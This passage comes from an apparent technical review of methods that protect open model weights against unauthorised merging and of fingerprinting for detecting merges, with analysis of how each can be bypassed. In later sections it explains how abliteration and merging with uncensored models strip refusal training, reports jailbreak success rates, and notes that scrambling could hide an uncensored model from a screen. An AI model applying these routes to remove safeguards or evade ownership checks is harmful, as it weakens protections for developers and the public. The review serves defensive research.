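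A defender could try to make the outputs less informative, for example by distorting the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the wrong answers while leaving its top answer unchanged. But a free-rider can ignore the probabilities and copy the top answers, which the defender can't make wrong without also giving honest users wrong answers.

With PaRaMS and MergeLock, a free-rider can learn from more than the model's final answers. The secret permutations and matrices cancel within each attention or feed-forward layer, so the output of every complete layer is also unchanged. A free-rider could train a fresh copy of the base model layer by layer to reproduce these outputs. Xu and colleagues found that, when examples are scarce, training a merged model on internal outputs of this kind works better than training it on final answers. Dropout would disturb the training signal a little, but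 probably not enough to matter.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Wei and colleagues accept that distillation works and reply that no sensible free-rider would use it. On their workstation, with 50 passes through each dataset, the average times were:

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by task arithmetic | 1.59 seconds | 5.08 seconds |
| Fine-tuning from the base model | 2.57 hours | 7.83 hours |
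| Distilling the protected model | 3.82 hours | 11.42 hours |

Distillation took about 8,000 times as long as merging. It also took almost 50% longer than fine-tuning a new model from the base, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack is impractical and that a free-rider would do better to train their own model.

The first comparison supports them to some extent. Many people merge models casually, downloading several and trying combinations, and a step that takes hours and requires suitable data would put off most of them. A breakable defence can still be useful if the people it has to stop are not very determined.

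The second comparison is much weaker, because fine-tuning from the base model requires labelled examples and distillation does not. Wei and colleagues count only compute time. All their datasets came with labels, so the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling, the most expensive part of the defender's work. If a task has good public labels, a free-rider can train their own model, so the defender has little to protect.

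They also object that distillation needs additional data. It needs more than merging, which needs none, but less than fine-tuning the base model, which needs the same inputs plus labels. They write in the main text that the free-rider needs unlabelled examples from the same distribution as the training data, but in the appendix that distillation requires the defender's private training data. The first description is correct for distillation in general. If the experiment used the original training images, though, a free-rider who has to find their own might get less than 82.3%.

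Even the extra machine time is probably avoidable. The free-rider can collect the teacher's answer to each image once and reuse it in all 50 passes. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much compute as running the model on it, so 50 passes take about as much as running the model 150 times on each image, and collecting the answers adds less than 1%. An overhead of nearly 50% suggests that the program ran the teacher again at every training step.

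Distillation is cheaper than training on fresh labels whenever

$$n\,h > E$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $h$ is the cost of having a person label one of them, and $E$ is the extra machine cost of distillation. For ViT-B/32, $E$ was 1.25 hours on one graphics card. If a person needs two seconds per image, labelling 27,000 satellite photographs takes 15 hours. The difference grows quickly when the labels require expertise. To train a model for mathematics, somebody has to write or check worked solutions, whereas a free-rider who distils needs only the questions and lets the protected model write the solutions.

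These defences give the least protection to the models that cost the most to make, if the money went into labels, because distillation costs about as much as the defender's final training run, however much the defender spent on annotators. They offer more protection when the inputs are hard to get. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on rare scans and published it with PaRaMS, a copier would have to find similar scans, which merging wouldn't require. This protection holds only if realignment fails, since realignment doesn't require scans either.

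Also, only one free-rider has to distil a protected model. They can then upload the student, and everybody else can merge it in seconds. Jang and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B/32 adapters took between 21 and 65 minutes to reach the target accuracy on one graphics card, and a distilled copy of a TRAP² adapter should take roughly as long. They didn't try this attack, although it needs little compute and would test their defence harder than either of the recovery methods they did try.

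### Comparison with tamper-resistant training

Other researchers have tried to protect open-weight language models against fine-tuning itself. In tamper-resistant training, the developer removes or suppresses a harmful ability, then trains the model so that further fine-tuning does not easily restore it. Some early methods seemed to withstand long attacks, but part of the claimed resistance disappeared when other groups retested them with changes to training settings such as the learning rate, dataset or random seed.

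There is good reason to be cautious about the recovery results for TRAP², which come from its own designers and cover only one amount of data. A defence that holds against one way of fine-tuning may fail against a slightly different one, and an attacker needs only one that works. A convincing test would vary the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of examples, and people other than the designers would choose the settings.

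The success rates of those attacks don't carry over to merging defences, because the two kinds of protection have different aims. A tamper-resistant model is supposed to lack the ability the attacker wants, so the attacker can't use it as a teacher and has to find training data elsewhere. A model protected against merging still has the ability, and anyone who runs it can use its outputs as training data. Even a perfect defence against fine-tuning would not prevent distillation, because the free-rider trains a fresh copy of the base model and never has to change the protected weights.

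## Combining protected models without averaging their weights

A free-rider can distil a protected model into new weights, or keep the released weights unchanged and combine several models without averaging their weights. The papers that propose the defences test weight merging, so predictions about other ways of combining models have to be based on how each defence works.

### Routers, ensembles and adapter switching

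The simplest alternative is a router, a program that reads each query and passes it to one of several complete models. It might send mathematics questions to one model and programming questions to another. If $r(x)$ is the model that the router picks for input $x$, the system returns

$$f\big(x,\eta(\theta_{r(x)})\big) = f\big(x,\theta_{r(x)}\big)$$

The two sides are equal because the defender's first condition requires the protected model to behave exactly like the original when it runs alone. Any defence that meets this condition has no effect on routing, however badly it damages a merged model. MergeBarrier, MergeGuard and TRAP² meet it only approximately, but a specialist model that loses a point or two of accuracy is still useful in a routed system.

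A perfect router would achieve the models' standalone scores. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* reports an average accuracy of 88.81% for eight separate ViT-B/32 classifiers and 67.23% when all eight are merged, unprotected, by task arithmetic. A router would match that merge if it chose the right model for 76% of the images, even if every wrong choice led to a wrong answer. These tests wouldn't even require a router, because the evaluation offers the model only one task's labels at a time, so whoever runs it already knows which specialist to use.

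Routing looks less attractive for language models. Li and colleagues tested three specialists derived from LLaMA-2-13B, both alone and merged. The first row of the table gives each protected specialist's score on its own task, which is what a perfect router would reach. Each score in the last row comes from a merge in which only that task's model was protected.

| | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
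|---|---|---|---|
| Protected specialists, used alone | 45.53 | 57.88 | 27.80 |
| Unprotected merge of three, task arithmetic | 30.81 | 59.82 | 33.80 |
| Unprotected merge of three, TIES | 44.65 | 67.55 | 30.80 |
| Merge of three with one protected, TIES | 6.20 | 9.81 | 0.00 |

The unprotected TIES merge scored nearly ten points higher on mathematics than the protected mathematics model. A router that sends every mathematics question to that model can't produce this gain, so in this case the defence does keep the gain from the free-rider. The gain on programming is harder to interpret, because the instruction model may itself be good at programming. If it is, a router could benefit by sending it programming questions, but Li and colleagues don't report its programming score.

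An ensemble runs every model on the same query and combines their outputs. Language models can be combined by averaging the probabilities they give each possible next token, as long as they share a vocabulary, which models with the same base usually do. If one model gives the token "12" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the ensemble uses 0.6. PaRaMS and MergeLock don't change these probabilities, so they can't affect the result. An ensemble might also recover some of merging's benefit on mathematics, since several models contribute to each answer, but the scores above don't measure this.

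Adapter switching is a form of routing in which all the specialists share one copy of the base model. The program loads several adapters and applies one at a time, at full strength. TRAP² training preserves exactly this use. Jang and colleagues' protected ViT-B/32 adapters averaged 88.1% alone, while the best data-free merge of eight ordinary adapters in their main experiments reached 51.4%. A program that picked the right protected adapter for 58% of the images would match that merge.

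### Stacking layers from different models

People also build models by stacking layers from different models, such as the first 24 layers of one followed by the last 24 of another. They often call the result a frankenmerge, although stacking doesn't average weights. Whether PaRaMS and MergeLock can stop this depends on what passes from one layer to the next.

In a transformer, each position of the input has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention or feed-forward block reads this list, computes a change and adds it:

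$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

PaRaMS and MergeLock change a block's weights in ways that cancel out within the block, so the protected block $F'_\ell$ gives the same output as the original $F_\ell$ for any input, including one from another model's layers.

A stack built from PaRaMS or MergeLock models therefore gives the same outputs as the equivalent unprotected stack, apart from rounding. It may still perform poorly, because its later layers may receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, but it will work if the unprotected stack does.

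A defender could try to block stacking by scrambling the residual stream as well. They would reorder the stream's entries using the same permutation throughout the network, and adjust every weight that reads from the stream or writes to it. The model's final output would stay the same, but its layers would no longer fit those of another model.

A free-rider with the base model could probably defeat this quickly. The permutation also reorders the columns of the table that turns tokens into the first residual stream. In Llama 2, each column has 32,000 entries, and fine-tuning hardly changes most of them. Matching the columns to the base model's should therefore reveal the permutation, which the free-rider could then reverse.

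In attention blocks, MergeBarrier's matrix cancels within each head, so the block works as before if the matrix respects the restrictions that rotary position embeddings impose. In feed-forward blocks, MergeBarrier uses a polynomial that is reliable only near the range of inputs that Li and colleagues recorded from training examples. In a stack, the layers below may come from another model and produce inputs outside that range.

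The residual stream would then carry the polynomial's errors into the next layers. Models with the same base may produce inputs similar enough for the polynomial to remain accurate, but the scores of a complete MergeBarrier model can't show whether they do, because its feed-forward blocks received inputs only from its own layers.

MergeGuard gives no guarantee for individual layers either. If its training spreads the skill throughout the model as intended, a stack that omits half of the layers would probably lose much of that skill.

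TRAP²'s loss covers models of the form $W_0 + s\,\Delta W$, with the same scale $s$ in every layer. A stack that takes half its layers from the protected model and the rest from the base model has $s = 1$ in some layers and $s = 0$ in others. The loss therefore doesn't train such a stack to work or to fail, and its performance depends on the weights that training happened to produce.

In the toy network used to explain TRAP², the protected weights were 10 and 0.12, which multiply to the required 1.2. If each weight is a layer, a free-rider could keep one protected layer and take the other from the base model, where both weights are 1. Keeping only the first protected layer gives 10 × 1 = 10, and keeping only the second gives 1 × 0.12 = 0.12. Both results are much further from 1.2 than the base model's 1. With the ordinary update, which changed only the first weight to 1.2, the same two combinations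 would give 1.2 and 1.

But if the weights that compensate for each other are in the same block, stacking would keep them together and the block would still work. A developer could test this without any training by switching off a protected adapter in half of the layers and measuring its accuracy.

### Mixture-of-experts models with averaged attention

A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router inside the layer sends each token to one or two of them. A free-rider can assemble one from fine-tuned models by using each model's feed-forward block as an expert. If the layer has only one attention block, the usual shortcut is to average the attention weights. Leaving out the normalisation steps, such a layer computes

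$$h = x + \bar{A}(x), \qquad y = h + \sum_i g_i(h)\,F_i(h)$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the attention block with averaged weights, $F_i$ is the feed-forward block of model $i$, and $g_i$ is the share the router assigns to $F_i$. PaRaMS's reordering has no effect on this layer, because each $F_i$ stays whole. But $\bar{A}$ is made by ordinary weight merging, so scrambled attention weights should ruin it.

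Merges of MergeLock models provide good indirect evidence that the defence would also work against a mixture of experts that averages the models' attention layers. MergeLock leaves the feed-forward layers alone, so averaged attention alone was enough to break those merges. In a mixture of experts, the same broken attention would supply the inputs to every expert. Wang and colleagues list one mixture-of-experts method, WEMoE, among those built on task arithmetic, but they did not test MergeLock against it, only against task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging. PaRaMS should also be effective here, because its attention scaling alone ruined merges of ViT-L/14 models.

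MergeBarrier's attention half is weaker than its feed-forward half. When Li and colleagues used only the attention half, the merged models' average score was 46% of the average for unprotected merges. One TIES merge of the mathematics and programming models solved 44.22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 63.76% without protection. A mixture of experts that averages the protected attention weights might therefore keep a useful share of the protected skill, if the polynomial feed-forward blocks work as experts.

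The free-rider will usually have to train the new routers, and this training might also repair the attention. Li and colleagues fine-tuned merges of fully protected MergeBarrier models on limited labelled data and report only slight improvements. However, those merges also had averaged feed-forward layers, with the base model's weights in place of the protected ones, so a mixture of intact experts could recover more easily.

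TRAP² would also interfere with averaged attention in some cases. Suppose the first weight of the toy network belongs to attention and the second to an expert. Averaging the protected attention weight of 10 with another model's weight of 1 gives 5.5. The protected expert then produces 5.5 × 0.12 = 0.66 instead of 1.2, and an unprotected expert with a weight of 1 produces 5.5. As with stacking, a real update might depend less on such pairs of weights.

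A free-rider can avoid all this by using the base model's attention in every layer and taking only the experts from the fine-tuned models. With PaRaMS and MergeLock, each expert computes exactly what it did before protection, so the combined model behaves the same as one built from unprotected experts. It lacks whatever the specialists learned in attention, but building it requires no secret matrix or realignment.

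The free-rider could keep those attention changes by realigning the protected attention weights to the base model before averaging them. The Anchor-Guided Attack should work as well on the averaged part of a mixture of experts as it did on ordinary merges, although the experiments covered only complete merges.

### Memory and computing cost

Merging is attractive mainly because the result is no larger than one of the original models. Llama 2 7B has about 6.74 billion weights, with 2.15 billion in attention blocks, 4.33 billion in feed-forward blocks and most of the rest in the tables for reading and writing tokens. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up 13.5 GB. The following table shows the same arithmetic for four specialists of this size. The adapters have rank 16 and modify every attention and feed-forward matrix, and the stack has 48 layers instead of the usual 32.

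| Combination | Memory for weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|
| One merged model | 13.5 GB | 6.7 billion |
| Router with four whole models | 53.9 GB | 6.7 billion |
| Ensemble of four whole models | 53.9 GB | 27.0 billion |
| Base model with four adapters, one active | 13.8 GB | 6.8 billion |
| Stack of 48 layers | 20.0 GB | 10.0 billion |
| Four experts per layer, one active | 39.4 GB | 6.7 billion |

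A router needs four times as much memory as a merged model, but hardly any more computation per token, because only one specialist runs. To save memory, the free-rider can leave unused models on disk. A drive that reads 5 GB per second would load one in just under three seconds, which is acceptable for someone who rarely changes tasks but awkward for a service with many users. If a router changes models mid-conversation, the new model has to process the earlier text again, since it can't reliably reuse the keys and values that another model computed.

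An ensemble of four models needs four times as much memory and computation as a single model of the same size. Each model also stores its own keys and values for the text so far. For 4,096 tokens in Llama 2 7B, these take up about 2.1 GB per model, or 8.6 GB for all four.

Adapters need little extra memory. Each has about 40 million weights and takes up 80 MB, so four add 2.4% to the size of the base model. TRAP² therefore gives a developer little protection against a free-rider who only wants access to several skills and can tell which one a query needs. It is more useful against someone who wants to combine skills within a single answer.

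Scrambling can make routing require more memory when developers release full weights. A free-rider can often approximate an ordinary fine-tuned model as the base model plus a small low-rank correction, and then switch between corrections as if they were adapters. MergeLock makes the difference from the base model large and high-rank, so this compression fails unless the free-rider realigns the weights first.

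They can instead quantise the models, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, four complete 7-billion-parameter models need about 13.5 GB, the same as one merged model at 16 bits, and fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. Quantising the merged model too would shrink it to about 3.4 GB, so the four models would still need four times as much memory, but 13.5 GB is no longer much of an obstacle for a hobbyist.

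Quantisation rounds every weight, so a protected model has to tolerate small changes. Li and colleagues checked this indirectly by measuring sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. MergeBarrier raised sharpness only from 0.57 to 0.58 for the mathematics model and from 0.63 to 0.65 for the programming model. MergeLock could do worse at 4 bits because its scaling factors spread the weights over a wider range of sizes, so rounding would erase more of the small ones.

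## What an unmergeable release could do for licensing and safety policy

A developer could want unmergeable weights for commercial reasons or for safety, and a defence that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for the other. A company that sells a model can tolerate some copying. It needs the cheapest way around the defence to cost more than the honest alternatives:

$$\min_{r}\,C_r \;>\; \min\big(C_{\text{train}},\,C_{\text{licence}}\big)$$

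Here $C_r$ is the cost of copying by route $r$, such as realignment or distillation, including the risk of getting caught. $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training a similar model without copying, and $C_{\text{licence}}$ is the price of permission to merge. If permission costs 500 dollars and distillation would cost 2,000 dollars in data, staff time and computing, most customers will pay for permission.

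Safety requires a much stronger defence than licensing does. Suppose a developer publishes one model that reads biology papers and another that plans laboratory work, but withholds a general model with both skills because it could help someone cause great harm. The defence has to hold against the most capable actor who wants to recombine the two narrow models. If 300 groups try and each has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance that at least one succeeds. A company using the same defence to protect licence sales would expect to lose about three sales to those 300 groups.

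The developer also controls only its own releases. If somebody else publishes an unprotected model with the same skill and base, the actor can merge that one instead. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models lag only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, so the actor might soon be able to use a public general model without merging anything.

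Researchers wrote the published threat model with commercial copying in mind. In *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, the free-rider is so sensitive to cost that they won't distil the model even when they can download the training data. The main assumptions fit the two uses as follows:

| Assumption about the free-rider | Commercial copying | Recombining withheld capabilities |
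|---|---|---|
| Can't afford retraining or distillation | Plausible for hobbyists, doubtful for companies | Fails against a well-funded group |
| Always takes the cheapest route | Plausible | Fails if the result is valuable enough |
| Wants a single merged model | Plausible, since one model costs less to run | Often false, since routing between models may be enough |
| Has a model with the same base | True of most people who merge | True for merging, but routing doesn't require it |
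| Has no unprotected substitute | Plausible for a distinctive product | Fails as soon as anyone publishes one |

### What merging does to safety training

Jang and colleagues present TRAP² as a way to close the "governance gap" that merging opens in safety training and licensing, but they tested it on image classification and school mathematics. The results show that TRAP² ruins those skills after a merge, but they don't show that it stops anyone from escaping safety training. In their plain-language summary for the conference, they claim only that TRAP² discourages unauthorised recombination, which fits the evidence better.

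Other groups have measured what merging does to safety. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, took three chat models with safety training and added either a mathematics adapter or an "uncensored" fine-tune, a version whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse. They used four merging methods and five coefficients, which gave 120 merged models, and sent each one 400 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers agreed. The share of requests that produced harmful answers was:

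| Chat model | Before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The apparent improvement from mathematics comes mostly from a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. Merging in a harmless skill therefore did no visible damage to Qwen and Llama, but it weakened Mistral, whose safety training was already poor. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Kozodoi and colleagues' finding that the choice of method greatly affected refusals. However, their safety training came from one adapter among five, whereas Ma and colleagues started with models that already had it.

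How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is also a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. With public jailbreak templates, Qwen's mathematics merges gave harmful answers to 66–76% of requests and Llama's to 22–24%, although the two had looked equally safe on plain requests. Merging isn't necessarily the cause, since Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 64% of the time before a mathematics merge and 60% after it.

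Refusal can even survive merging better than other skills. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of two versions of the small model Gemma-3-1B, one trained to refuse harmful prompts and the other to classify them. With all four merging methods, the merged model kept refusing but lost most of its ability to classify. The refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the classification vector in each layer, which probably explains why refusal survived.

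### Would an unmergeable release have prevented the damage?

The worst cases that Ma and colleagues measured came from merging an uncensored model into a chat model. People who upload uncensored models usually want them to spread and have no reason to protect them against merging, so any protection would have to come from the chat model's developer.

Scrambling the chat model before release wouldn't help, because everyone who fine-tunes it starts from the same scrambled order. Their models still line up with one another and with the chat model, so they merge as usual. PaRaMS and MergeLock can protect a model that nobody has fine-tuned further, but not one that the other models in the merge were fine-tuned from. TRAP² might make the chat model more fragile, but this merge leaves the chat model's update at full strength, and TRAP² trains the model to work at full strength.

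Removing the refusals directly is easier than merging anyway. A technique called abliteration finds a direction $r$ in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing, and removes it from the weights. Taking $r$ as a vector of length 1, this multiplies an attention output matrix $W_O$ by $I - rr^{\top}$. With MergeLock, the released matrix is $B^{-1}W_O$, and

$$\big(B^{-1}W_O\big)\big(I-rr^{\top}\big) = B^{-1}\big(W_O(I-rr^{\top})\big)$$

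The right-hand side is what MergeLock would have produced from a model whose refusals had already been removed. The scrambling still cancels when the model runs, so abliteration works exactly as well as on unprotected weights.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs' survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, found that merges made up only 547 (4.4%) of the 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety training. Producers released about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced abliteration to a single command. After that, they released about 338 a month. 10a Labs sorted the repositories with a language model and didn't check its precision, so the exact share of merges is uncertain, but blocking them would make little difference unless the 4.4% figure is far too low.

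Protecting a safety adapter against merging could make merged models less safe. If the safety adapter in the experiment by Kozodoi and colleagues had been unmergeable, anyone who wanted a working merge would have had to leave it out. They suggest that programs that select adapters by accuracy may already leave out the safety adapter when it lowers the score.

The Mistral result is the strongest argument for an unmergeable release. If the mathematics adapter had resisted merging, nobody could have used it in a merge that weakened Mistral's refusals. But the same protection would have blocked the Qwen and Llama merges, which did no visible harm.

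People also merge a chat model with its own base model, for example to make its stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that this lowers scores on a test of toxic text to about the base model's level, while hazardous knowledge stays roughly constant. The paper treats the public base model as a "Safety Floor" and argues that merging therefore adds no new risk. This argument is mostly persuasive, but a partly merged model might follow instructions better than the base model while refusing less than the chat model, and a knowledge test wouldn't detect that. An unmergeable chat model would prevent the merge, but the base model would still be public.

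### MergePrint: detecting a merge through its outputs

A developer can also allow merging and try to detect it afterwards. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint for this purpose, a secret prompt that gets a particular answer from the owner's model but not from other models. In the paper's main example, the prompt is near-gibberish and the answer is "transformer". An owner who suspects that a commercial service contains their model can send it the prompt and check the reply, without access to the weights.

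Merging normally dilutes such a fingerprint until it disappears. The owner can't know which other models a free-rider will use, so MergePrint trains the fingerprint on a simulated merge that shrinks the owner's changes to a fraction $\alpha$ of their strength:

$$\tilde\theta_{\alpha} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{own}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

TRAP² uses the same scaling to train a whole skill to fail at reduced strength, whereas MergePrint trains one answer to survive it.

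The owner first chooses the answer $y$ and then searches for a prompt $x$ that already makes it fairly likely:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_x\; \mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta_{0.3};x,y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{pre}};x,y)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The minus sign favours prompts that don't produce the answer in the base model, since otherwise the owner could accuse innocent people. The search starts with a random string of 32 tokens and replaces one token at a time. The owner then adjusts the weights so that the answer appears even at a tenth of normal strength:

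$$\theta_{\text{own}}^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta_{\text{own}}}\; \mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta_{0.1};x^{*},y)$$

Because the prompt already suits the model, this takes only 18 training steps. The whole procedure takes less than ten minutes.

Yamabe and colleagues put a fingerprint into WizardMath-7B and merged the model with the chat version of Llama 2. They could still detect the fingerprint when WizardMath made up only 10% of the merge, whereas two earlier kinds of fingerprint had almost vanished at 50%. When they left the simulated merge out of the fingerprinting procedure, the merged model almost never gave the secret answer if WizardMath's share was 70% or less.

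The fingerprint also survived merges of up to six models. When the researchers added a seventh, Swallow-7B, which had further training in Japanese, the fingerprint disappeared under TIES. When a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model with the fingerprint made up 10% of a merge, the fingerprint appeared in about 60% of replies under task arithmetic. Adding the fingerprint changed WizardMath's benchmark scores by an average of 0.15 points. None of seven models without the fingerprint gave the secret answer.

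MergePrint doesn't cover distillation. A student model learns from ordinary prompts, which never trigger the secret answer, so the fingerprint is unlikely to carry over. Yamabe and colleagues also leave mixture-of-experts models for later work.

A more immediate weakness is that the secret prompt looks nothing like a normal question. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports an attack in which the service uses a small language model to filter out improbable text in incoming prompts. This defeated MergePrint's check every time without making the service less useful.

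Newer fingerprints also survive merging in their designers' tests. The one in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) separated fingerprinted models from others perfectly at every mixing ratio tested, though only for merges of two closely related versions of Qwen3-1.7B. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a message over many replies and adds an error-correcting code, so the owner can recover the message even if merging corrupts some of it. This fingerprint survived four merging methods on three model families. Neither result shows that the fingerprint would get past a filter designed to stop it.

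### Combining a fingerprint with a licence

A licence can forbid merging, but the owner still has to find out when someone does it. Yamabe and colleagues consider an owner who publishes fingerprinted weights under a restrictive licence and keeps the fingerprint's prompt and answer secret, along with the original weights. More owners may soon have terms to enforce, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licences with acceptable-use policies are taking a growing share of downloads from open-use licences. A fingerprint would also survive if somebody uploaded a derivative with the wrong licence on its page.

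A matching reply isn't proof by itself, because an accuser could search for a prompt that makes somebody else's model output a chosen word. The owner would need to show that they chose the prompt and reply before the dispute, perhaps by depositing a cryptographic hash of them with a third party on the day of release. Yamabe and colleagues concede that their verification procedure is still naive and that using fingerprints as evidence will require further policies.

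Showing the prompt to a court or an opponent also uses it up, so an owner would want several. Yamabe and colleagues put 20 fingerprints into one model, and the secret answers appeared 83% of the time on average when that model made up 10% of a merge. From this they calculate a chance of about $4\times10^{-16}$ that all 20 would fail. That figure assumes the failures are independent, but one filter for strange prompts could block all 20.

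An owner could combine a fingerprint with a defence by adding the fingerprint before scrambling the weights. A free-rider who realigned the weights would probably restore the fingerprint along with the skill, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the free-rider then faced a 20% chance of a 10,000-dollar penalty, copying would cost an extra 2,000 dollars on average, which could make a licence cheaper.

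An owner who sells permission to merge also needs a way to grant it. MergeLock's secret matrices could serve as the key. TRAP² has no key, and Jang and colleagues leave merging by permission outside their method's scope, so a paying customer would need a separate, unprotected version. The owner could put a different fingerprint in each customer's copy to trace leaks.

Fingerprinting does little for safety policy. It lets the owner identify a merge only after someone has made it, and the owner cannot query a model that someone runs privately.

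### What legitimate users would lose

People often add adapters made for a base model to other models fine-tuned from it. These adapters don't fit scrambled weights. Suppose a user adds a query correction $\Delta_Q$ to MergeLock's released matrix $W_QA$. Reversing the scrambling on the sum gives

$$(W_QA + \Delta_Q)\,A^{-1} = W_Q + \Delta_Q A^{-1}$$

The user effectively has an unscrambled model with a scrambled adapter. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters, the same kind of mismatch ruined them. With PaRaMS, corrections to the feed-forward layers would change the wrong neurons, though this is an inference from the algebra. Users could still train new adapters on the protected model.

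Blocking merges would also block some ways of making models safer. Song and Zheng describe merging as an efficient way to improve a model's alignment. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) penalises changes in the directions that matter most for safety, and reports safer merged models in five model families with no loss of usefulness. Ma and colleagues remove the part of each task vector that overlaps with refusal. In the Qwen merge with the uncensored model, this cut harmful answers from 46% to 18%. These methods need weights that line up, so they should fail on scrambled models unless the user realigns the weights first.

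Ma and colleagues can also use this overlap to screen a model before anyone merges it. The overlap was about 0.99 for their uncensored models and 0.001 for mathematics, but the screen missed a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. The screen would probably stop working on a scrambled model, because the task vector consists mostly of scrambling. Someone could therefore use MergeLock to hide an uncensored model from the screen.

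The effect on quantisation is less certain. Simple 4-bit methods round a group of weights to about 15 evenly spaced values, and the largest weight sets the spacing. If the largest weight is 1, the values are about 0.14 apart, and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.29. If scrambling multiplies the largest weight by 10 and leaves the other unchanged, the values are 1.4 apart and the 0.3 becomes zero. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on the scaling factors and the quantisation method. Nobody appears to have published a direct test on PaRaMS or MergeLock. For TRAP², Jang and colleagues trained adapters on a quantised base model for one pair of image tasks, and the protected adapters, used alone, worked as well as ordinary ones.

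There is much better evidence that protected releases damage other people's merges. When Jang and colleagues merged one protected adapter with one ordinary adapter at a scale of 0.8, the protected skill consistently collapsed and the ordinary one often deteriorated too. They acknowledge that someone could misuse such methods to disrupt other people's merges, which is one reason they advise labelling protected releases. A note in a README file won't stop a program that downloads and merges adapters automatically, so hubs would also need a machine-readable tag.

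### Adoption

As of early October 2026, no developer, model hub or regulator appears to have adopted or publicly proposed unmergeable releases, and no licence appears to provide for them. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, because a company could scramble its weights without announcing it. Researchers could look for such models by comparing fine-tuned weights on Hugging Face with those of their stated base models. MergeLock changes the attention weights far more than fine-tuning does, so a release protected with it would be easy to spot.

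Policy discussions of open weights have concentrated on kinds of tampering other than merging. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes research on making models resist misuse and harmful fine-tuning, and calls the available techniques immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends similar research, and says that worst-case risk assessments must consider what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers could add merges with popular public models to those assessments for very little money, even if they never release an unmergeable model.
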